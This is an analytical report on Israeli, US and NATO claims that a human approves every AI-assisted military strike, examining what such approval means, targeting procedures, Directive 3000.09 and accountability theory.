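# Official claims that a human approves every AI-assisted military strike

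## What the claim says and how to judge it

Armed forces in several countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence and to find and rank possible targets. Their governments tell the public and one another that a person still makes the final decision on each strike, a statement this report calls the claim of human approval. Israeli, US and NATO officials have made versions of it, usually in response to the worry that machines now choose whom to kill.

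Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American campaign against Iran in 2026 as head of US Central Command, made the claim in a video on 11 March. US forces had by then hit more than 5,500 targets inside Iran. DefenseScoop reported him as saying, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," and adding that the same was true of what not to shoot and when. He also said AI tools reduced work that used to take hours or days to seconds.

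Cooper put it differently at a Pentagon briefing on 16 April. According to the transcript in Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), he described teams using AI to sift information and speed up decisions, and said that "humans are always in the loop in this process." Having a human in the loop normally means that forces fire only after a person authorises it. But the process Cooper had just described was sifting data, and a person can be in that loop just by reading the output.

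### Four things the claim can mean

A listener can take "humans make the final decision" in at least four ways:

1. A person authorised the strike. Someone with the rank to do so said yes before anyone fired.
2. A person examined the evidence. Someone looked at the intelligence behind the target, and not only at the software's conclusion, and formed a view of it.
3. A person could have refused. The approver had the time, the information and the freedom to say no.
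4. A named person will answer for the result. If the strike kills the wrong people, a particular individual has to explain the decision to somebody with the power to act on the explanation.

Authorising a strike, examining the case for it and answering for it are separate acts, and one can happen without the others. An officer who clears a list of targets in a few seconds has authorised every strike without examining any of them. An analyst may study a file for a whole day in a unit where nobody ever turns a target down. A defence minister may have to answer to parliament for a strike whose file no minister ever saw. Approval is nominal when the approver lacks the time, information or freedom to reach a different decision.

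A log entry can establish that a person authorised a strike. To establish that the approver examined it first, an investigator would need records of what the approver saw and for how long. To establish that the approver was free to refuse, the investigator would need a count of refusals and some idea of what happened to the people who refused. The investigator can see whether anyone answers for the result only after something has gone wrong.

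Cooper clearly claimed that a human authorises each strike. His defenders can fairly argue that this also implies some real consideration, since someone who clicks through a list without reading it has hardly made a "decision" in the ordinary sense. But he did not say that anyone must explain the decision, and a listener who concluded that an officer would answer for a mistake was adding to what he said.

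### Where approval sits in a strike

US and NATO planners use a six-phase targeting cycle that starts with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the results. A simpler sequence is more useful for judging the claim: intelligence collection, target nomination, legal and civilian-harm review, commander's approval, strike, and assessment. Real operations repeat steps or take them out of order, and software can be used at nearly every step.

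Militaries collect more intelligence than people can read. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled that his staff left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts. Task & Purpose reported that he favours AI in target selection because it processes large amounts of data quickly. Software that sorts intelligence and suggests targets or attack options to people is called a decision-support system. It does not fire weapons itself. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) recount in *Stop Saying "AI"* that militaries have used such systems since the 1970s. Early versions used complex decision trees that specialists built by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from large volumes of data.

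Wood and colleagues distinguish systems that process intelligence, for instance by translating an intercepted call or spotting a tank in an image, from systems that nominate targets and from autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human input at the time. A decision-support system cannot fire, so somebody outside the software has to order the strike, and "a human authorised it" is almost true by definition. An official who says this rules out an autonomous weapon but leaves open how much of the judging was done before the file reached the human.

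Target nomination is the step at which a person or program proposes someone or something as a target, before anyone approves a strike. Official and outside accounts of Israel's systems disagree about this step. *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (Israel Defense Forces [IDF], 2024, last updated October 2026) describes two tools. Habsora ("the Gospel") combines data and suggests buildings and other objects for an analyst to look into. Lavender is a database that cross-references intelligence about members of armed groups. The IDF says neither tool can be the sole basis for identifying a target. An analyst must examine the sources independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target.

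Wood and colleagues, who rely mainly on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, say that Lavender ranks people by a risk score and flags the highest-scored for possible lethal action. *Israel's Targeting AI*, published by the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, summarises similar media accounts of the Gospel. In those accounts, the analyst merely confirms a target the system has produced before it goes to the commander.

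The dispute is therefore over who nominates targets, which matters less than one might expect for the bare claim that a human approves. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that even a system that creates targets would count as decision support, and a commander would still approve or reject its output. Both accounts are compatible with a person authorising targets, but only the IDF's is compatible with a person examining them independently.

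In the legal and civilian-harm review, officers and lawyers check that the target is lawful, that the attackers will take feasible precautions, and that the expected civilian harm would not be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, a test known as proportionality. According to reporting that RUSI summarises, the Gospel's output comes with an estimate of likely civilian casualties, so a reviewer may be weighing a number from the same system that proposed the target.

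The next step is the commander's approval, which is what officials generally mean by the final decision. The IDF says explicitly that operational commanders, not analysts, approve strikes, but it also describes an earlier approval, in which an intelligence officer approves the target. It is unclear whether the commander's approval comes before or after the assessment of civilian harm. In one passage, the IDF places precautions and the proportionality assessment after a commander has approved a target for strike. In its answers to frequent questions, it places them before the approval of an attack. The two passages are consistent if commanders approve twice, first the target and then the attack. If they approve only once, the first passage means that they do so before civilian harm has been assessed, which makes a large difference to what the approver knew.

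An aircrew, drone crew or gun crew carries out the strike, and staff then assess what it did. This assessment gets little attention in public statements about human control, but it is often the military's first chance to learn that it has hit the wrong people. Any later explanation depends on what staff record during the assessment.

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, which the civilian-harm monitor Airwars produced with the AI Now Institute, describes an invented strike that follows such a sequence. An algorithm flags a disused community centre. A phone enters the area, and software intercepts and translates a text message that includes the words "launching soon". Another program rates the phone's owner seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy force, the threshold for classing him as a member. The analyst on duty does not speak the dialect, cannot reach a translator and has three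 minutes. The analyst skips some of the evidence and confirms the score. Command "quickly signs off" and sends a surveillance drone, whose software classifies the people loading trucks at the site as men of military age. The analyst then concludes that the cargo is probably linked to recent attacks, and an urgent recommendation to strike follows.

Critics of the technology wrote this story, and it isn't evidence of how often anything like it happens. But it shows that if a commander acts on that recommendation, an official can truthfully report that a human approved the strike. People made choices at several steps, though almost all the facts they had came from a program.

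### What accountability requires

Authorisation, examination and the freedom to refuse all come before a strike, while answering for the result comes afterwards. The word "accountability" needs care here, because officials and critics both use it to mean anything from having good intentions to serving a prison sentence.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, which may be an official or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. Consequences range from criminal penalties to a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them.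 For example, an ombudsman who can only publish a finding may still prompt a parliament to act.

Bovens includes the last element because he thinks the possibility of sanctions, even if no one ever imposes them, distinguishes being held to account from giving out information without commitment. Some scholars would leave it out and count reporting, justifying and debating as enough. In *¿Qué es la rendición de cuentas?*, a Spanish reworking of his 1999 essay on the concept, the political scientist Andreas Schedler divides accountability along much the same line. Answerability is the duty of officials to inform others about their decisions and justify them, and enforcement is the capacity to punish officials who have violated their duties. Answerability also requires a dialogue, in which people can ask further questions when the first answer doesn't convince them.

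Accountability in this sense requires both answerability and enforcement. An officer who explains everything to an inquiry that has no power to act is answerable but not accountable. He is also not accountable if his superiors quietly dismiss him without explaining why to anyone outside, because he has faced a consequence but the public has learned nothing about the strike.

By this standard, Cooper's video of 11 March was not an act of accountability. It had no forum, since nobody could question him in it, and Bovens explicitly excludes information that officials direct at the general public. It also concerned future conduct ("will always"), whereas accountability concerns something a particular actor has already done. The April briefing comes a little closer, because reporters were there to ask questions and Bovens accepts press conferences as an informal kind of account-giving. But Cooper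 still described a general practice and gave no account of any one strike. A general assurance can still matter later if a court or legislature uses it as a standard for judging a particular strike.

Iran says the 28 February strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolchildren. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reported a month later that Democratic senators had asked Secretary of War Pete Hegseth in a letter for information, including whether AI had played any part in selecting the target, and that nobody had yet confirmed or ruled that out. The letter amounts to accountability only if Hegseth has to reply, the senators can question him about his reply, and an inadequate reply can have consequences.

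It is also hard to say who the actor is. Bovens uses the term "problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders struggle to work out who can answer for it. A forum can hold the organisation itself to account, start with the person at the top, pick any member to stand for all, or judge each individual on what they contributed. Bovens thinks the last approach is the fairest for punishment. It is also the hardest to apply to an AI-assisted strike, because an analyst, an intelligence officer, a lawyer, a commander and a crew each handle part of the decision, and engineers and commanders settled much of it earlier when they built the software and set its thresholds. The claim that "a human decides" directs attention to the last individual in that sequence, who may be what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person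 who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.

### Seeking acceptance and deserving it

Officials who make the claim want their audience to accept what their forces do. Seeking acceptance for a practice is legitimation, whether or not the practice deserves it. In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) describes strategies organisations use to gain legitimacy, maintain it and repair it after damage. He also distinguishes three grounds on which audiences grant it: self-interest, moral approval, and familiarity that leads them to take a practice for granted. The claim of human approval looks like an appeal to moral approval. With enough repetition, it might come to work through familiarity, as people stop examining it.

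According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy*, the political theorist David Beetham argued in 1991 that a power relationship is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of" people's beliefs, and that simply believing it is legitimate does not make it so. The research service GSDRC lists his three requirements: power must conform to established rules, those rules must rest on beliefs that rulers and ruled share, and the ruled must have given some evidence of consent.

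Beetham's test suits the claim of human approval rather well, because the claim relies on a belief many people hold, that a human ought to weigh the decision to kill. The practice fits that belief if commanders really weigh the decision, but fails the public's own standard if their approval is nominal, however many people the official statement has reassured. An opinion poll can therefore show that legitimation has worked, but judging whether the practice is legitimate requires knowing what the approvers do.

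A reader can judge any version of the claim by asking who approved the strike, what information they based the approval on, whom they answer to, and what the consequence is if their explanation fails.

Cooper's March statement answers the first question with "humans" and touches on the second only by mentioning vast amounts of data. The IDF goes much further. It identifies the analyst, the intelligence officer and the commander by role, and commits itself to assessing civilian harm for each strike using all reasonably available information. It binds the commander to international law and to its own orders. It does not name a court, inspector or committee that could question the commander afterwards, or any penalty for a wrongful approval. Israel has military prosecutors and courts, so the omission does not prove that nobody can question the commander.

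## What Israeli and US officials have said

The IDF's web page on Habsora and Lavender is the most detailed of a series of Israeli statements that began in April 2024. American officials made most of their statements in 2026, first during a contract dispute with an AI company and then during the war with Iran. Small differences in wording matter in both cases, because saying that a commander approves every strike is a much stronger claim than saying that software doesn't replace commanders.

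### Israel, 2024 to 2026

In early April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Lavender had played a central role in the bombing of Gaza. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces the army's written reply to the newspaper's questions. The reply consists mostly of denials. The IDF said it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", and it called Lavender simply a database. The IDF also said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that a target meets the legal definitions, that procedures require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each target, and that "exceptional incidents" are examined and investigated.

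In its reply, the IDF said that commanders judge proportionality but only implied that they also approve strikes. Nadav Shoshani, an IDF spokesman, made the claim of human approval explicit on social media on 7 April, after the White House had said it was looking into Israel's use of the tool. The news agency UPI (2024) quoted him as writing that "every intelligence target requires the approval of an intelligence officer and a field commander." He added that commanders decide independently whether to attack.

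Shoshani committed the IDF to two approvals by two different people, which is more than any American official has promised. His statement applies only to targets that come from intelligence work. Troops who find a target during a firefight presumably follow a different process. UPI also questioned his insistence that Lavender was not a list of people eligible for attack, since Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target and a database of Hamas members would in effect list potential targets. The IDF's best answer is that an analyst must first confirm that a person is a member, so much depends on the quality of that confirmation.

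The denial about prediction is harder to defend. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, explained a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". The officer said that the military first used it in Gaza in 2021. The tool used positive unlabelled learning, in which developers give an algorithm data on people the military already suspects and on many others about whom it has no confirmed information. The algorithm identifies characteristics the suspects share and rates everyone else by resemblance, which most people would call predicting whether a person is a terrorist.

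Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology, but it could not establish which. The IDF could also reply that a program that rates people does not "identify" anyone, because an analyst does that later. Still, the officer's account is hard to reconcile with the April denial, and the IDF's current web page has no sentence like the one about prediction.

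The IDF first published that page on 18 June 2024, in English, for a general audience. The IDF used it to set out Shoshani's account as a formal sequence of analyst, intelligence officer and operational commander, and to reject as "completely false" the claim that its tools "autonomously select strike targets". +972's sources made a slightly different allegation, that officers treated the program's output "as if it were a human decision", which means officers were present and nominally in charge. The requirement that analysts examine each suggestion independently answers that allegation if analysts followed it.

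The IDF words its denials carefully. It says Habsora and Lavender cannot be the "sole basis" for identifying a target, which still allows them to be the main one. It also says they do not select or generate targets "on their own", which is true of any tool whose output a person has to confirm. An earlier IDF statement, quoted by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, went further and described Habsora as a way to "produce targets at a fast pace" with automatic tools. RUSI noted that the IDF has also said it was aiming for a complete match between Habsora's recommendation and the analyst's own identification. If an army measures success by how often the two agree, it will find it hard to tell whether the program is accurate or the analyst has stopped checking.

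The IDF (2025) conceded more in January 2025, in a long reply to a New York Times article about the first weeks of the war. Three officers, among more than a hundred people the newspaper interviewed, described units in which "an individual was considered a confirmed militant if he was simply listed on Lavender". The IDF replied that it knew of no such cases, that they "would constitute a breach of IDF protocols", and that it would examine any irregular incident suspected to have resulted from such a breach.

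This commitment is more useful than the general ones because the IDF named a specific practice and called it a violation. The IDF also said it could not assess the relevance or credibility of unidentified sources, so an officer who wanted an investigation would probably have to give up anonymity and provide details.

The same reply shows that "a commander" can mean different people at different times. IDF regulations can move the authority to approve attacks between levels of command and require a more senior officer when estimated civilian harm passes a threshold. The IDF said it had adjusted its operational regulations immediately after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and many times since, but had left some approval authority at the same level. It also acknowledged that officers could not use some measures for estimating casualties in certain phases, and argued that this was lawful because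 the law requires only what is feasible. So an official could truthfully say that a commander had approved a strike even if the army had recently lowered the rank required and the commander had a poorer estimate than usual of who was inside the building.

The IDF updated its web page on 19 October 2026 without listing the changes, but earlier documents allow a partial comparison. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, cites the page under its original date and paraphrases the procedure, including the trained human analyst, the approval by an authorised intelligence officer and the wider targeting process. In January 2025 the IDF summarised what it had previously published, using nearly the same words as the current page, and said that human analysts always identify the targets and that the tools focus them on information relevant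 to their research. The page still opens by describing the media attention to the two tools as recent, which suggests that the October revision was light. The core of the procedure therefore seems not to have changed since 2024, but the comparison doesn't show whether the question-and-answer section at the end of the page is new.

In its answers to that section's seven questions, the IDF promises that people assess the intelligence and identify targets, that an authorised operational commander decides on each attack, and that the process includes checks on distinction (telling military targets from civilians), proportionality and precautions. The wording is a little weaker than in the body of the page, where an analyst must independently examine the basis of a Habsora suggestion. In the answers, the analyst "must assess the available intelligence", which an analyst could arguably do by reading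 the program's summary.

The IDF does not say how long an analyst or commander spends on a target, how often they reject one, or how often an approved target turns out to be wrong. It claims that the tools reduce errors. In its January 2025 reply it said its estimates of civilian harm had "high accuracy rates", and in a statement to the Washington Post, reprinted by the NZ Herald, it said the tools had if anything "minimised collateral damage". It gave no figures for any of these claims. Secrecy explains some of this, since an enemy could exploit the details of a review procedure, but the share of nominations that officers rejected in some past year would be of little use to Hamas.

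The IDF does not say, in these answers or elsewhere on the page, who the commander is accountable to, and all the safeguards it lists there apply before an attack. Its replies of April 2024 and January 2025 did mention investigations after attacks, and in the January 2025 reply it said its mechanisms were handling many hundreds of incidents and allegations.

### The Pentagon and Central Command

Two years before the Iran war, US Central Command acknowledged using AI to find targets. Its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said in February 2024 that machine-learning algorithms known as Project Maven had helped identify the targets of recent strikes in Iraq and Syria, which numbered more than 85, according to Airwars. American officials have therefore had less reason than Israeli ones to dispute the software's role in nominating targets, and have mostly said only that people make the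 decisions.

The Pentagon's first prominent assurance of 2026 came out of a contract dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. In January Hegseth had issued a memorandum on adopting AI faster, which required suppliers to accept that the military could put their models to "any lawful use", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 26 February, a day before the Pentagon's deadline for the company to give way, the department's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said on social media that the military did not want to use AI "to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", according to ClickOrlando's *US military would only use Anthropic's AI technology in legal ways* (2026).

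Parnell described what the Pentagon wanted at the time, which is weaker than a rule about what its forces may do. He was talking about autonomous weapons and did not say who approves targets that software nominates. Even for autonomous weapons, "without human involvement" excludes very little. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a briefing for members of Congress, explains that Pentagon policy requires a person to study the conditions and choose to deploy the weapon, but lets the weapon act on its own afterwards. Because a person has to launch it, a drone that chose its own targets after launch would still involve a human.

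The Pentagon would not write the assurance into the contract as a duty in terms that satisfied Anthropic. The company said the new language it received "made virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses it objected to. Parnell wrote that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Salcedo, 2026, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense*). His argument was reasonable, since voters never chose Anthropic to supervise the armed forces, and doing so is partly Congress's job. But AP reported that he gave no details of what "all lawful purposes" would cover, so the public had only his word and existing law to rely on.

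Some critics think the Pentagon had already weakened its own rules by then. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), the January memorandum "apparently removed" a requirement about the judgment of people who operate autonomous weapons. This claim is probably too strong, since the Congressional Research Service still described that requirement as current policy in late March.

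The war began on 28 February, two days after Parnell's post, and officials' assurances shifted from weapons to targeting. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces had hit more than 2,000 targets by 5 March, half of them in the first 24 hours. That month Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, told a reporter that AI generated "points of interest" for analysts and helped them narrow down what to look at. Jewish World Review's *War Games* quotes him as saying of the people in charge, "The tools do not replace them or make targeting decisions." He added that target selection depends on a rigorous legal process involving commanders.

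Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the Maven Smart System in stronger terms than "points of interest". It lists three core functions for Maven, which the software company Palantir now builds: generating targets, matching them with munitions and assessing the damage afterwards. Claude, an addition to Maven, helps operators use its other parts and does not recommend targets directly. Hawkins and Defense One may be describing the same output. An analyst can treat a flagged building as a point of interest or as a target that needs only a signature, and Hawkins's phrase implies the first but is not evidence for it.

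In his 11 March video, Cooper promised that humans will "always" make the final decisions, which is the most absolute of the American statements. He did not name the AI systems his command was using, as DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted.

On 16 April, during a ceasefire, Cooper joined Hegseth and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at a Pentagon briefing, where they presented the campaign to reporters as a success. New Kerala's *US Military Uses AI in Iran Operations, Highlights Human Oversight* (2026), an agency report of the briefing, includes Cooper's remark that humans are always in the loop. This is weaker than the March promise, but nothing suggests that he meant to retreat from it. He seems to have regarded the two phrases as interchangeable, and many listeners probably did too.

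In June an unnamed Pentagon official went further in a statement to the news site NOTUS. Its article *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the official as saying that department policy ensures a human in the loop "for critical operational decisions", without defining "critical". The official added that "the human operator and the chain of command", not the software, are responsible for using any AI tool lawfully. No other American statement comes as close to identifying who will answer for a mistake. But the official assigned responsibility to everyone from the operator, listed first, to the top of the hierarchy, and did not say who can demand an explanation from any of them.

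The same official said the department's position in Directive 3000.09 is that an operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced a 2012 version and applies across the armed forces and the department. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, so the wording discussed here is from January 2023.

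The best-known provision of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This duty falls on the people who design and buy weapons. They can meet it by giving the operator a usable way to exercise judgment, whether or not the operator uses it in a particular strike. The directive also requires those who authorise or operate such weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. These provisions do not require a person to approve each strike.

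Under the directive, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must approve certain autonomous weapon systems before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them before the military fields them. These approvals cover types of weapon, and the officials have no part in deciding whom a weapon hits once it is in service.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in late March, says that US policy does not forbid weapons that act alone, contrary to common belief. The directive defines autonomous weapon systems as those that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Analysts also call such weapons "human out of the loop". The directive subjects many of them to the senior review, which the deputy secretary of defense can waive for urgent military need.

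The category that analysts call "human in the loop" does not guarantee a human decision on each target. The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons as those that engage only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected, so one selection can cover a whole group. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that describes "appropriate" as "a flexible term", with no fixed level of judgment that suits every weapon or situation. This flexibility is sensible because a ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles cannot approve every interception, and a rule that made them try would get them killed. But a standard flexible enough for missile defence gives little guidance on how carefully an officer must study a file before bombing a house.

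The unnamed official's account of the directive is therefore wrong, or at least very loose. The directive defines weapons that operate without a human in the loop and sets out how officials may approve them, so it can't also be a policy of always having an operator in the loop when forces use autonomous capabilities. The official may have meant that somebody always decides to deploy the weapon. That would fit the text, but most people would take "in the loop" to mean much more.

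The directive's scope matters more than its standard for the software that officials were defending in 2026. The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Maven is a decision-support system and does not fire weapons, so on an ordinary reading the directive does not cover it. CSIS argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that runs from detection to strike as a weapon system, and that this requires a new definition. That proposal would make little sense if the present definition already covered such software. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* is more conservative and favours updating the directive's existing definitions.

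Some of the directive's wording applies more broadly. It reproduces the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, the first of which requires personnel to "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" while remaining responsible for the use of AI capabilities. That principle is not limited to weapons, so it plausibly applies to an analyst using Maven. But "appropriate" is open to interpretation here too, and the principle does not mention strikes.

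If the United States has a rule that a person must approve each target, it must be elsewhere. Defense One reports that department policy "still requires that all targets be selected by humans", but doesn't identify the policy. Such a rule is more likely to be in the military's targeting doctrine than in a directive on weapon design. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of that doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou (2026), *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, which cites Bloomberg's reporting from internal documents. Cooper told reporters the same month that humans are always in the loop.

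Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) adds a detail from the same reporting: the doctrine reportedly envisages a possible move to systems in which AI initiates actions under human control, while stressing that humans initiate them under current rules. Sputnik belongs to the Russian state and has an interest in making the Pentagon look reckless, though this detail partly supports Cooper. If it is accurate, his statement matched the rules in force when he made it. It would also mean that his "always" might not hold for long, since his own military was planning for the rules to change.

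Congress may set a firmer rule. In June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth about any revision that "curtails the ability of commanders and operators to exercise human judgement" (Gallego 2026). The Senate's draft defence bill for the year would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. This would extend the directive's phrase from weapons to planning, and so to decision-support systems, but the senators did not define the phrase either.

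### What each government is bound by and what outsiders can check

Israel has described a procedure, and the United States has mostly made a short, sweeping promise. This is partly because the IDF was answering detailed allegations from its own officers, while Cooper was reporting on a war in its second week.

| | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|
| What officials assert | An analyst identifies each target, an intelligence officer approves it, and a commander decides whether to strike. | Humans always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. AI tools do not make targeting decisions. |
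| What the government binds itself to | An internal procedure that requires those steps, and a separate assessment of civilian harm for each strike. | A directive that weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment". It excludes systems that are not weapons. The law of war applies to every strike. |
| What an outsider could check | The wording of the public statements, and whether they agree with one another. The IDF summarises the procedure but does not reproduce it on its page. | The text of the 2023 directive. Congress's defence committees must also receive notice of changes to it. |

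The Israeli procedure governs how people use Habsora and Lavender to identify targets, but the public has to rely on the army's account of its contents. Anyone can read the American directive, though it is mainly about something other than using such systems to identify targets.

Members of Congress have better access to information than the public. The Congressional Research Service reports that the secretary of defense must by law notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons. The secretary must also tell Congress about waivers and, until the end of 2029, send the committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. From these notices and reports, Congress could learn that the weapons policy had been quietly weakened, but not how long anyone at Central Command looked at a target that Maven had proposed.

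In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data, exposed by accident, in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and gave population figures for each that were consistent with a census about ten years old. It also included civilian movements and a running count of attacks. The data resembled journalists' descriptions of a system for monitoring the evacuation, and it also appeared to relate to projecting the civilian harm an attack would cause.

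Human Rights Watch could not definitively confirm where the data came from or how the army used it, so the data doesn't prove that commanders relied on old population figures. It is still relevant to the IDF's promise to estimate civilian harm from all reasonably available information. A commander can weigh each strike individually, as the procedure requires, and still be badly wrong about how many people are in the building if the estimate starts from a bad count. To test the promise, an investigator would need the estimate the commander saw for a particular strike and the number of people who were actually there. Neither government routinely publishes these estimates. Human Rights Watch studied four Israeli tools but could not document when and where the military was using them.

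## What NATO and its European members have said

NATO bought a version of the Maven software that US forces later used against Iran, but it has published much less than Israel or the United States about who approves a strike. The alliance has 32 members and its own military staff but owns hardly any weapons, so in a war its headquarters would run the software and member governments would supply nearly all the aircraft, missiles and crews. An official who promises that a human will decide is therefore speaking both to the public in each country and to the other governments, which may have forces in the same operation.

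### Why an alliance needs the claim

NATO is open about wanting public acceptance. In NATO's 2021 AI strategy, members warned that hostile states and others might use disinformation to create "public distrust of the military use of AI", and they agreed to counter it, partly through strategic communications. One of the outcomes in NATO's plan for autonomous systems is that "public audiences trust the Alliance" to use such systems responsibly. There is nothing improper about seeking legitimacy in this way, but officials who expect distrust to come from an enemy may mistake reasonable doubt for propaganda.

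Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, told a conference in Brussels in 2026 that a misinformation campaign was targeting the software's maker, Palantir. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* reports his speech and also notes that the Dutch House of Representatives had called for an alternative to Palantir within two years, and that a French general had asked whether France should adopt Maven "blindly". Neither of these doubts is misinformation, and both concern dependence on an American supplier more than who approves strikes, which may be why NATO officers talk so much about who owns the data.

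Other governments need the assurance because they lend intelligence, bases and aircraft to operations that foreign officers help plan, and they share the political damage if a strike kills the wrong people. Summers (2026) points out in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that even a lawful strike can split a coalition. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser tells the commander whether the force could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser says whether it should. No rule settles whether a lawful strike should go ahead, and 32 governments may disagree, so each wants to know that somebody will consider the question. Summers urges allied governments to agree now on which judgments should remain human.

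The allies' confidence in one another has weakened. *Europeanising NATO* (2026), from the Estonian think tank ICDS, recounts that Europeans assumed American policy would stay within the principles the allies had agreed, and that AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with them. The think tank's researchers think Washington has since "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's strategy in favour of speed. They have a reason to stress this change because they are arguing for a European AI industry, but the Pentagon's reported revision of its targeting doctrine is consistent with their view. European ministers who assure parliament that humans decide are partly vouching for American practice.

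### The principle of responsibility and accountability

NATO comes closest to a collective claim of human approval in one of the six Principles of Responsible Use in its 2021 AI strategy. Under that principle, "Responsibility and Accountability", NATO and its members committed to ensuring that AI applications "will be developed and used with appropriate levels of judgment and care" and that "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability".

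The first half of NATO's principle closely follows the Pentagon's principle of 2020, except that the Pentagon requires its personnel to exercise judgment, while NATO does not specify whose judgment it means. A programmer's careful testing might therefore satisfy it. The second half is firmer, but it does not mention strikes or approval, and it does not say who is responsible. That person could work for the government that owns the missile, the NATO command that ordered its use or the agency that bought the software. NATO also treats accountability as a result of clear responsibility. By Bovens's definition it is not, because naming a responsible officer creates neither a forum nor consequences.

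The principle of "Explainability and Traceability" might be more useful to an investigator. It commits members to AI that people can understand and check, including through review methods and sources, so it is relevant to what records exist after a strike.

Members describe the six principles as a "baseline" that leaves existing national and international obligations unchanged. In its revised strategy of July 2024, NATO named the principles again but did not restate or change their text. It also listed "accountability in human-machine teaming" among a growing set of issues that deserve its attention, acknowledging that it still had work to do on the clear human responsibility it had promised three years earlier. NATO continues to present the two strategies together as its current policy.

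NATO set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in 2022, with one nominee from each member, to put the principles into practice. NATO's project leaders periodically assess their own compliance, and national governments can choose to use the board's tools. The board's first stated aim is to build trust, including with the public, and it must not "raise unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. It deals with projects, and its terms give it no role in examining strikes.

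A research group at NATO's Science and Technology Organization found broad agreement that "meaningful human control" is necessary but differing views on what it involves, according to Nordic Defence Sector's summary of the group's report. The group identified 17 possible methods, from design guidelines to measures of how well operators understand a situation, but found no universal solution.

In *Context is Everything*, Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025) sort military operations into 75 contexts by domain, type of operation and intensity of conflict, and argue that NATO's principles require something different in each. They write that ethical and legal standards demand full human control over weapons in high-intensity combat, but that nobody can supervise every action in cyber defence, so accountability there shifts towards designing predictable software and overseeing it at a higher level.

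### Maven from purchase to full capability

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys much of the alliance's technology, concluded the Maven purchase on 25 March 2025, six months after setting out the requirement. A spokesperson told the defence publisher Janes that members had agreed to buy from Palantir without competing bids. In its announcement, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), NCIA promised better "intelligence fusion and targeting" and "accelerated decision-making". Neither the NATO officials nor the Palantir adviser quoted in it said who would make the decisions.

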